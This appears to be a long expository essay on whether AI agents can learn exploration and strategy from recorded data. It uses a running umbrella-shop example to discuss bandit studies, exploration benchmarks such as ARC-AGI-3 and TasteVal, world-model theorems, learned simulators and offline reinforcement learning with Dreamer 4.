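Lampinen and colleagues point out that their causal structures were small and had no feedback loops, and that few experiments were possible. They expect models to develop more robust strategies if they also train by acting. Three features of their set-up make it easier than running a shop.

The demonstrator never made a bad decision, but real managers change the price and the window display in the same week and then credit the display. A network can average out mistakes that differ between managers, as the chess networks did with players' mistakes, but it will copy a mistake that most managers make.

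The variables were also given. If nobody has thought of the season, trials on price, display and opening hours will not identify it as a variable, so the manager has to suspect that the list is incomplete.

Finally, the trials carried no penalty, and they ended before the model was given its goal. A shop loses money every week it charges a bad price, so the manager must keep deciding whether to continue testing or settle for the best price so far. A fixed routine doesn't help with that decision, and language models were poor at it for several years.

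### When every trial costs something

The standard test is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a version with five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of 500-press runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never tried it again. The only set-up that worked reliably combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a running summary of each button's results that a separate program calculated.

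*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found related faults in Google's Gemma 2 models. The smaller models tended to repeat whichever action was most common in their history, even if its rewards were low. The paper suggests that this tendency is left over from prediction training. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided it but settled too soon on the best action it had found so far.

If models explore badly by default, they may still be able to learn from records of someone who explores well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained small Qwen models to imitate a standard algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB. At each step it picks the option with the highest value of

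Q + C × √(ln t / N)

where Q is the option's average reward so far, N is how often it has been tried, t is the number of rounds so far, and C sets how much to explore (0.5 here). The second term is a bonus for options that nobody knows much about. Suppose the shop has kept its umbrellas by the door for 96 days, with good sales on half of them, and by the till for four days, with good sales on one. The door scores 0.5 + 0.11 = 0.61 and the till scores 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79, so UCB tries the till again.

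The larger model learned this well from 32,000 recorded decisions with the calculations written out. Its examples came from games of only 50 rounds, but over 300 rounds it chose the best option 81.3% of the time, compared with 80.6% for UCB itself and 63.1% for the model before this training. However, a model trained on games that paid 0 or 1 made systematic arithmetic mistakes when some payouts were negative.

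Chen and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for matching UCB's choices in games it played itself. In its written reasoning, the model ended up using a slightly different formula, with ln(N + 1) in place of ln t. Under that formula the till scores only 0.57, so the umbrellas stay by the door. UCB's bonus for a neglected option keeps growing over time, so UCB always returns to it eventually. Without that growth, one unlucky week can rule out the till for good. The altered rule still did slightly better than UCB on average, because a good early guess is usually right, so a model can closely resemble UCB and even outscore it while lacking this safeguard.

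### Looking without noticing

Larger and newer models have struggled with less mathematical kinds of exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an environment before they knew their task. The agents explored poorly, and in some cases then did worse than if they had started the task immediately. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes poor exploration to developers optimising agents to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. If that is right, some of the weakness comes from practice with the wrong incentives, and better records of experiments wouldn't fix it.

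Agents can also fail to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in agents' working environments. In 97.54% of attempts at a set of tasks with simulated email and calendar apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw a notice that a certain command would return the full solution. It used the command in 0.53% of attempts. The model may sometimes have held back because using an answer key looks like cheating. But on a different set of tasks, more reasoning raised the share of discovered solutions that it looked at from about 18% to 46%, which suggests that it had often just not thought enough. Training another model to imitate successful runs on a narrow set of tasks made it less likely to use the solutions than training it on a broader set did.

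By September 2026 the best models could learn a good deal from experiments of their own design. *ExplorationBench* (2026) includes a small programming language whose manual is wrong. A program that should print 100 prints 127, because the language makes an undocumented change to every whole number. A model writes test programs over four rounds, sees what they print, and then solves 70 new tasks without running any code. In the best of its three attempts, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 3.8% to 89.0%. Models that had the same number of turns but no feedback finished between 0.5% and 11.0%, so the improvement with feedback can't have come from what the models had read.

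The same benchmark tests whether models do better when they choose experiments as they go than when they are given the experiments and results. Nine of the ten models did worse when given the test programs and results from their own best attempt than they had done in that attempt. Chance could explain a good part of the difference, because the comparison is between the best of three attempts and a single replay, and results varied widely between attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, finished at 79.0% in its best attempt and 6.2% in its worst. Another possible explanation is that a test is most useful when the model has just thought of the question it answers.

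### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to try the controls, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player also has to recover from wrong assumptions and carry lessons from one level to the next. People can solve all of the games, but The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

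GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

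The notes show how it worked. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for where things were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. When it could also run code, it wrote a simulator of one maze game, with its guards and patrols, and a tool that compared the simulator's predictions with what happened. It was building a world model during play and correcting it by experiment, which is what Javed wanted an agent to do, although here the model's weights stayed fixed. ("Can learning from new experience itself be learned by imitation?" covers learning that outlasts the session.)

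Experiments in these games are easier to interpret than experiments in a shop because the games are deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a single trial can settle a question. The manager who moves the umbrellas and has a good Thursday has learned very little, because sales also vary for other reasons. The same model was much less successful at diagnosing the failing systems in ACED. In both tests its score rose a lot when it could keep more of its own history, so some of its apparent weakness at experimenting comes from poor record-keeping.

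### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on work where experiments are expensive and their results are noisy. It has eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model being tested acts as the researcher, deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The same second model writes the code in every attempt, so the model being tested can't make up for poor judgment by programming well. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

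Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and limits, and compared models with the best human attempt at each problem. A model counts as twice as efficient if it needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the expert reached in 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

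The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance variation, which a shop manager would also need to do. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

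When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which suggests that a clear score had helped the models a great deal. But the comparison favors the experts, who had seen their scores, and with only four problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this weakness isn't peculiar to models.

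As in the five-variable world, someone else had chosen the problem. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) looked at how well models choose research questions in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions.

TasteVal shows that a model can be an excellent experimenter, but not that it learned this from records. Opus 5.5 was trained extensively after it learned to predict text, and practice on coding and research problems could have taught it to experiment. GPT-4, the earliest model in the comparison, scored only 0.03, but it differs from Opus 5.5 in size, data and almost everything else, so the gap can't be attributed to any one kind of training. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training for this skill directly, and that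 it may be a by-product of general improvement. But that improvement could have come from training on prediction or from practice, and TasteVal doesn't separate the two. Doing so would require comparing a base model with copies of it that had trained further, some only on records of experiments and others by running experiments themselves.

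## Does a world model presuppose the agent it is meant to produce?

A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI suspected that only another AGI could gather the data and build a simulator good enough to train AGI. This is the sceptical argument's fourth premise. If it is right, a model can't learn to run a shop by practising on simulated customers, because only an excellent manager could have produced the simulation.

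The comment runs together three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Collecting the right data already takes purposeful exploration.
- A model of a world with people in it must already contain strategists.
- The model has to be accurate in places where only a skilled agent would go.

### Choosing what to learn from

Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. That isn't circular by itself, since the data might already exist. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, goes further. It argues that agent AIs, which act, will become more intelligent as well as more useful than tool AIs, which only answer questions, largely because agents can choose what to learn from.

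For example, suppose every customer would pay up to the same unknown price for an umbrella, somewhere between nothing and $20. A learner with a log of random prices needs roughly a thousand entries to find that limit to within two cents. A learner that sets the prices needs ten attempts, because it can start at $10, go to $15 if the umbrella sells or $5 if it doesn't, and keep halving the range. In general, finding the limit to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε random prices or about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones.

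Gwern adds two reasons why a fixed set of records is hard to learn from. First, experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so their records don't show what happens after one, and this gap lets an imitator's errors grow. Second, the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a log of random movements may contain no successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see how close it came, and try a better one, but in Gwern's view a tool AI can't improve itself this way. Gwern's example of such an agent is AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves and then went far beyond them by playing against itself, in positions that no human game had reached.

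This is a strong argument that chosen data are better than unchosen data, but a much weaker one that the chooser has to be a strategist, because a few lines of code can halve a price range. The chooser also doesn't have to be the learner. Gwern points out that a Go program would learn far more from positions in human games than from random ones, and a program can learn from those games without having played them.

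### Predicting people who plan

A world model that simulates a high street for a learner running a shop must include a rival shop that reacts to what the learner does. A cleverer rival requires the model to contain more strategic ability.

Suppose the rival charges $12 in the first week and then charges whatever our shop charged the week before. Our shop makes $300 in a week when both charge $12, $400 when it alone cuts to $9, $200 when both charge $9, and $50 when only the rival has cut. Past managers picked between the two prices more or less at random, which earns about $2,490 over ten weeks on average, and the rival's habit is obvious from their log. A program with this model of the rival can check all 1,024 ten-week plans. The best plan is to hold at $12 for nine weeks and cut in the last, which earns 9 × 300 + 400 = $3,100. Probably none of the managers ever did this, and neither the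 model of the rival nor the program that checks the plans has much strategic ability.

Real rivals are harder to predict. If the owner across the road plans a season ahead, a model that predicts that owner well must somehow capture the planning. So the charge is correct here, but it is an odd objection to the idea that prediction can produce strategy, since Sutskever's and janus's arguments both rely on predictors coming to contain strategists. Their reasoning would be circular only if engineers had to build the strategist by hand before training. Instead, training on prediction pushes a network towards a strategist whenever the records include people who plan. Gwern similarly notes that the danger of a tool AI containing planners seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the part of agents.

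The strategists in the model, though, will be only about as good as the ones in its records, and the model may predict their moves without being able to act well itself, for the reasons in "Does predicting skilled agents make a model a skilled agent?" The price example suggests that planning with the model can still outdo those strategists, because a search over an ordinary rival's predicted responses can find a better plan than any the rival would have thought of.

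### Being right where nobody has been

A good strategy tends to lead away from the records. If forty mediocre managers each ran one shop, the log can't show what happens to a manager with six. Planning makes this worse, because a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted results, and some predictions look good only because they are wrong. ("What have agents trained only on fixed records achieved?" covers policies that exploit such errors.)

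But the model doesn't have to be right about everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, point out that success in long tasks often depends on a few bottlenecks. For an agent that shops on the web, these might be logging in, picking the right version of a product and submitting the order form. An agent's model can be completely wrong about things its plans never rely on. The shop model has to predict correctly whether the bank will extend the shop's overdraft in November, but not what customers will say about the weather.

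This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the bottleneck in a new strategy could easily be something nobody has recorded. It also raises the question of how much of a world model a capable agent needs, which has a mathematical answer in small, well-defined worlds.

### From a policy back to a model

In principle, getting from a world model to a policy is straightforward, because a planner can use the model to work out which actions make a given goal most likely. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent can't do without a model. A policy that is good at many multi-step goals determines a world model, even if nobody designed the agent to have one. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that agents could skip the model and just react to the world, because the world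 is its own best model.

Their agents live in a world with a finite number of situations, all fully visible, with probabilities that don't change over time. Every situation is reachable from every other. P is the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain next situation, and a world model is a set of estimates P̂ of all these probabilities. Two numbers describe how capable an agent is:

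- **Goal depth n.** A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the warehouse, then loading the van, then returning. It can also offer a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- **Failure rate δ.** For every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

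The theorem states that anyone who can ask the policy what it would do for different goals can calculate estimates that satisfy

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at a depth of 2, which is useless because guessing 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. The bound falls to about 0.11 at a depth of 51 and about 0.03 at 501.

The proof uses a kind of bet. Suppose that charging $12 for umbrellas on a rainy morning sells out the stock with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this gives the shop agent a goal that covers the next ten rainy mornings on which it charges $12. To meet the goal, the agent must either turn the radio on now and then sell out on at most r of those mornings, or leave the radio off and then sell out on more than r. The radio only shows which option the agent has picked and has no effect on sales.

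A good agent picks the likelier option. The chance of selling out at most twice in ten mornings is 38%, and at most three times is 65%, so the agent leaves the radio off when r is 2 and turns it on when r is 3. The observer sees the switch at 3 and estimates the probability as (3 − ½)/10 = 0.25. With a hundred mornings, the switch comes at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The bound includes the failure rate because the two options are almost equally good near the switch, so an imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late.

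The first action is one sub-goal and each morning adds two more, so N mornings make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Substituting this depth into the bound gives √(P(1 − P)/(N(1 − δ))). Apart from the factor 1 − δ, which allows for failures, this is the standard error of an estimate from N recorded trials. An agent's competence at goals that span N trials therefore lets us estimate the probability about as accurately as watching N trials would.

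Even quite bad agents must contain a model if their goals are long enough. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but at a depth of 501 its model still gives a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability. With δ = 0.1 and the same depth, the error on a probability of 1% can be as large as 0.7 percentage points. A shop agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still have a poor estimate of how often suppliers go bankrupt.

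An agent needs a world model to plan over many steps, but not to pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues show that a policy can be optimal for every goal that concerns just the next step and still reveal nothing about the probabilities of different outcomes. If umbrellas sold equally well at every price, for instance, any choice of price would be optimal, so watching those choices would reveal nothing about how well umbrellas sell.

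### Does the theorem support the sceptic?

The theorem supports the sceptical argument's first premise, that strategy needs knowledge of what actions cause. It also makes that premise less of an obstacle, because the knowledge doesn't have to be separate from the policy. If imitation produced an agent that was good at enough multi-step goals, the agent would contain a world model even if nobody had trained it to have one. This is consistent with the chess networks, which played well in new positions after learning only to predict moves.

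The theorem does not show that either the agent or the model must come first. Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy and learning a world model as informationally equivalent, and Zhu showed that one network can learn both from the same log. The theorem also does not restrict where the policy came from, so it applies equally to an agent that learned from records and to one that learned by acting.

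However, an agent can have the information it needs to act well and still lack the ability. The rules of chess contain everything a perfect player needs to know, but most people who know the rules play badly. Turning a model into a policy takes computation, often a great deal. The theorem shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent, but not that the agent uses that model.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random world with 20 situations and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. Their agents learned a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour and then planned with it. The researchers tried to recover the world's probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With the longest goals, the average error was 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely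 at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The agents were designed to plan with a model, so finding one inside them is no surprise. Their training data matters more to the circularity charge. It came from random behaviour rather than purposeful exploration, and the agents could then pursue long goals that had played no part in collecting it. But the world has only 100 combinations of situation and action, so 10,000 random steps cover each an average of 100 times, whereas Gwern's robot arm could move at random for far longer without gripping a cup.

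Richens and colleagues also conclude that some online learning, meaning learning from interaction as it happens, will be necessary in many domains, which is more favourable to the sceptic. Real systems are open, complicated and full of confounding, so nobody will be able to learn an accurate model of these domains in advance, and without one an agent can't be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. The speed of the environment limits how fast online learning can go.

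### Worlds that change or hide things

The theorem covers new goals in a fixed world, but strategic agency also requires coping with changes in the world. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. They also prove the reverse, that such a model is enough to find good policies under those changes. When an agent is close to optimal, the error in its model grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of optimal performance.

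Suppose a stallholder decides each morning whether to sell umbrellas or sunglasses by looking at the pavement, because wet pavement predicts rain well. Then the council starts washing the pavement at dawn. A stallholder who had learned only that wet pavement and rain go together would bring umbrellas every day. One who had learned that rain wets the pavement, and not the other way round, would ignore the pavement after hearing about the washing. The theorem is narrow because it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as choosing what to sell based on the weather. It doesn't cover decisions like cutting prices, which changes what a rival charges.

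Richens and colleagues note that coping with changes in the world takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can act optimally for every goal in a fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

Both theorems also assume that the agent is told which task or world it faces, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out. A shop manager isn't told that a rival is about to start a price war and has to work it out from what has happened so far. The paper therefore examines what an agent needs to remember instead of what its policy reveals.

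The original theorem also requires that the agent see the whole world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the world and choose partly at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that always chose between the two options by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the world. Cifuentes also shows that in fully visible worlds, much simpler goals with only two alternatives each are enough to recover the model.

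The extension's goals refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without ever knowing it. After the first choice, moving at random is optimal for the goals used in the proof, because there is no deadline and a random walk eventually reaches every state. Cifuentes says that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. A shop faces such a penalty, because it would go out of business if it changed its prices at random until the right situation arose.

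If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent doesn't have to know the hidden world. But Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that it needs a memory that distinguishes any two histories that call for clearly different predictions. For example, if two suppliers ceasing to respond changes what a shop agent should expect, an agent that has just seen this must be in a different internal state from one that hasn't. Nayebi also requires competence only on average, not at every goal, which is closer to how anyone would test a real system. In fully observable worlds, average competence is enough to recover the effects of interventions approximately, but not counterfactuals, as we would expect from Pearl's hierarchy.

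Average competence matters because no realistic agent is good at everything. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent is less than optimal and its choices depend only on its goal and current situation, then for any chosen failure rate, some long enough goal will make it fail more often than that. They therefore work out which parts of the world an agent must have modelled accurately, given the particular goals it is good at. Their test takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent understands a bottleneck we already know about, but can't discover new ones.

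These results fit the third version of the charge fairly well. In worlds small enough for proofs, competence and accurate modelling go together, piece by piece. An agent that is reliably good at running six shops must have a decent model of running them, and the question is how it could get one.

### Improving both in turns

Two things that depend on each other can still develop together, as long as neither has to be finished before the other starts. Engineers have built learning systems this way for decades.

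Sutton published an early example, called Dyna, around 1990. A Dyna agent takes a step in the real environment and uses the result to improve both its policy and its world model. It then takes several imaginary steps in the model, improves its policy with those too, and returns to the real environment. In Sutton's later textbook with Andrew Barto, an agent needs about 25 attempts to learn a good route through a small maze without imaginary steps, but only about three with 50 imaginary steps for each real one.

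DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, did the same with neural networks and a far better planner. Its networks started with random weights, and nobody programmed the rules of the games into its model. For each position, the system used the model to simulate sequences of moves, estimated how well each would turn out, and played a move that looked good. Training then adjusted the model to predict rewards and results better, and adjusted the policy towards the moves the search had favoured. As the model improved, so did the search, which led to stronger games and therefore to data about the positions that stronger players reach. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new standard on 57 Atari games.

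MuZero shows that a world model can help produce a skilled agent without first being accurate about the positions only such an agent would reach. At each stage, the model only had to be good enough to find moves a little better than the current ones. MuZero also learned to deal with clever opponents without being given one, because the same networks chose the moves for both sides.

So the dependence isn't a vicious circle in general. MuZero shows that a good simulator doesn't require a finished agent. But it leaves open whether a system can do without interaction, because every cycle of its training includes real games, not just imagined ones, and without their results the model's errors would go uncorrected. MuZero counts as learning "without interactive real-world experience" only on the lenient reading, which allows practice in games. A system couldn't practise that way on a real high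 street, where it can't make a million attempts.

### Borrowing other people's exploration

A learner can also enter the circle without interacting, because the purposeful agent needed to produce the data can be somebody else. People have been opening shops, starting price wars and going bankrupt for thousands of years, and they have written much of it down. A network trained on those records starts with the results of extensive exploration, as a young seal hunter does by copying an elder. Scientists also carefully chose the experiments they reported in journals, so a reader gets some of the advantage Gwern attributes to chosen data.

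This seems to me the best reply to the first version of the charge. Its weakness is that people tried the actions that seemed sensible to them and recorded what they found interesting, so a system attempting something new may need a fact that nobody had a reason to look for. The learner can't send the old shopkeepers back to try a different price. The first and third versions of the charge then describe much the same practical problem, a shortage of coverage, whose size varies by subject.

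### Can language models serve as the simulator?

If people's exploration were enough, a language model trained on their writing might already be a useful world model. The reader at Understanding AI who suspected that a good simulator needs another AGI imagined one AI as the game master in a role-playing game while another AI tries things out. The second AI would be limited by the game master's view of the world, and someone later asked in the same thread whether the game master might mistake fiction for fact.

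Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in five text environments. They gave a language model the history of an interaction and the agent's next action, and asked it to predict the environment's response. In one test they prompted large general-purpose models with three worked examples. In another they trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced most of these records by attempting the tasks, and the records included its failures.

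| Environment | Best prompted model, exact predictions | Small trained model, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (school science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Language models simulated these environments well mainly after training on interaction records, and general reading alone left large gaps. The scoring exaggerates those gaps. A prediction counted only if it matched the real response exactly, so a prompted model could predict the right outcome and still be marked wrong for its wording. Exact matching probably contributed to the zeros in the last row. The prompted models are also more than a year old. GPT-6 Astra wrote a simulator of a maze game while playing it, which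 suggests that newer models need less help, although it could check its simulator against the game.

Predicting one step is easier than staying accurate over a whole task. Li and colleagues tested the latter by having agents attempt tasks inside the simulator, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. For WebShop the figure was only 67%, largely because the simulator had to invent search results. When the researchers initialized the simulator with real search results, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulator had lacked information about the catalogue's contents, which strategic skill could not have supplied.

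These replays also directly test whether a simulator has to come from an agent as good as the one that will use it. GPT-4o, which made the records, succeeded at 58% of the real household tasks, and GPT-5 succeeded at 91%. When GPT-5 worked inside the simulator built from GPT-4o's records, 87% of its attempts still succeeded on replay. In the science tasks, GPT-4o succeeded at 35% and GPT-5 at 68%, while 61% of GPT-5's simulator attempts succeeded on replay. In both settings, a mediocre agent had produced a simulator good enough for a much better one. In the online shop, however, GPT-5 fell from 51% to 31%, barely above GPT-4o's 29%.

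Weak agents had more trouble than strong ones in some simulators. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, often took actions that made no sense for the task, and the records contained few examples of what happens after such actions. This is a small-scale example of Gwern's point about experts' records. Li and colleagues trained another simulator of the science tasks on the same number of records, drawn from four agents instead of one. This variety helped more here than greater skill would have, raising the success rate of GPT-4o-mini's replayed attempts from 49% to 81% of the rate for its real ones.

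A simulator is useful for producing an agent only if the agent can learn from it. In the science environment, a small model trained on 1,000 successful runs from the simulator did about as well as one trained on 1,000 runs from the real environment. Agents also benefited from checking a purchase in the simulator before making it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate in the online shop rose from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, but was only 62% when 50 were allowed.

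Li and colleagues have shown that a different agent, and not a very good one, can do the interacting, at least where the rules are fixed and tens of thousands of attempts are easy to run. They haven't shown that reading alone is enough, because the records behind these simulators came from interaction. A real shop, by contrast, has only one history, and for most of it the manager charged prices that seemed sensible.

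## What have agents trained only on fixed records achieved?

Even a single shop's records can contain the steps of a better plan than any its managers followed. Suppose one manager bought umbrellas for $4 each in July and sold them early, in November, for $6, making $2 on each. Her successor bought the same umbrellas for $8 in November and sold them for $12, making $4 on each. Buying in July and selling at $12 would have made $8. Both steps are in the records, although no manager took both.

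An agent that imitated the better manager would make $4. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to find the $8 plan using only the same fixed records.

### Joining records together

Many offline methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. They work backwards through the records using the rule

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

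where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions available there. In November, with umbrellas in the stockroom, clearing them is worth $6 each and holding out for the full price is worth $12. Buying in July costs $4 and leads to that same stockroom, so it is worth −4 + 12 = $8. The method can join the first half of one manager's year to the second half of another's because the two records pass through a shared situation.

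The join can fail if the log leaves out something important about that situation. If the July umbrellas were cheap because they were flimsy, and nobody recorded that, the learner will wrongly expect customers to pay $12 for them in November. The missing season column misled the learner in a similar way in the discount example.

### The attraction of untried actions

The maximum in the formula causes a second problem. Suppose ten possible prices would each bring in $100 a week, but the log has little evidence on any of them, so each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $20. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $131 on average. The learner picks that price and overestimates its revenue by about $31 a week. The formula then carries this error into its estimates for earlier decisions, such as how many umbrellas to order.

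In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent corrects this mistake when it charges the price, earns $100 and lowers its estimate. An offline learner can't try the price, so it never discovers the error.

Practising in a learned simulator doesn't remove the problem. Suppose past managers charged between $9 and $12 for an umbrella and sold about thirty a week at every price. A model trained on their log might predict thirty sales at $90 as well. A policy that practises in this simulator will eventually learn to charge $90, and further practice will reinforce that choice.

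The usual remedy is to make the learner pessimistic. Developers subtract a penalty from the predicted value of actions for which the records contain little evidence, or penalise the policy for departing from what the recorded people did. The learner then avoids the $90 price because nobody charged it, but can still choose the plan to buy in July and sell at $12 because somebody took each of its steps. The penalty also discourages brilliant ideas that nobody has tried.

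### How much coverage is enough?

Coverage has a precise measure. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) compares how often a new policy and the recorded expert reach each situation x at a given step:

C = the largest value of d_new(x) / d_expert(x)

Here d is the probability of being in that situation. If the new policy has a full stockroom in 90% of Novembers and the old managers had one in 10%, the ratio is 9. If the old managers never had one, the ratio is infinite. The paper proves a limit on what imitation from fixed records can do, then shows that the limit disappears when C is finite. The data its method needs grows at most in proportion to C⁴, or C² under an extra mathematical condition.

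Without good coverage, a learner can need an impractical number of records. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that when a fixed policy collects the data, the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, even if nothing in the environment is random. The proof uses a version of a combination lock. If a lock takes ten steps to open, with four options at each step, and any wrong option sends you back to the start, someone choosing at random will open it about once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. A learner that makes its own attempts needs at most 31, because it can repeat the steps it has already worked out and try a new option at the next one. Favouring some options over others while collecting the data increases the number of records needed in the worst case.

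But this result applies to records made by someone who didn't know the combination. A single record from someone who did know it contains the whole answer, which is why offline learning from people's records has a chance of working. The theorem is most concerning for strategies that nobody has yet worked out.

More records don't always help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that data about situations no policy could reach can create enough uncertainty to make a learner fail, although a learner that could act would never encounter those situations. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes another exponential bound, which holds even when the data cover every feature the learner uses to describe a situation. These are all worst-case results, so we can't use them to predict how well a system will do on the records people actually leave.

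### Learning Minecraft without playing it

The best-known attempt is Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). It learned to mine diamonds in the computer game Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. A player starts with nothing, chops wood to make a wooden pickaxe, uses that to mine stone for a better one, then mines and smelts iron for a third, which can dig out diamonds. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of 2,541 hours of play by contractors whom OpenAI had hired for an earlier project. The recordings include video, every mouse and keyboard action, and a log of events such as a player crafting an item.

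The network first learned to predict Minecraft. One part compressed each video frame into a short description, and another learned to predict the next description from earlier frames and actions. Together they form a world model that generates the game in response to a mouse and keyboard, at the speed of the real game, on a single chip. A person tried 16 tasks inside the generated game, such as building a wall and riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in the best rival model.

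The network then learned a policy and a reward model by predicting, given one of 20 tasks such as mining iron ore, what the contractors did and when the event log recorded success. The policy imitated only stretches of play in which somebody completed a task, but the world model kept training on an unselected sample of play, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict that attempts usually succeed. Hafner and colleagues also prevented the task from influencing the predicted frames. Players looking for diamonds find them more often than other players, so a model given the goal might have produced a diamond whatever the agent did.

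The agent then practised inside the world model, which stayed fixed throughout. Starting from a moment in the recordings, the policy played on while the network predicted the rewards. A value function estimated the rewards that would come after the imagined sequence ended. Training made actions more likely when they led to better results than the value function had predicted, and less likely when they led to worse ones. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy it had started from. This form of pessimism guards against actions that look good only because the recordings contain too little evidence about them.

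### How well it played

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. They ran the same test on several agents trained only by imitation. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Agent | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
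| Imitation from scratch | 86.5 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from Gemma 3 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
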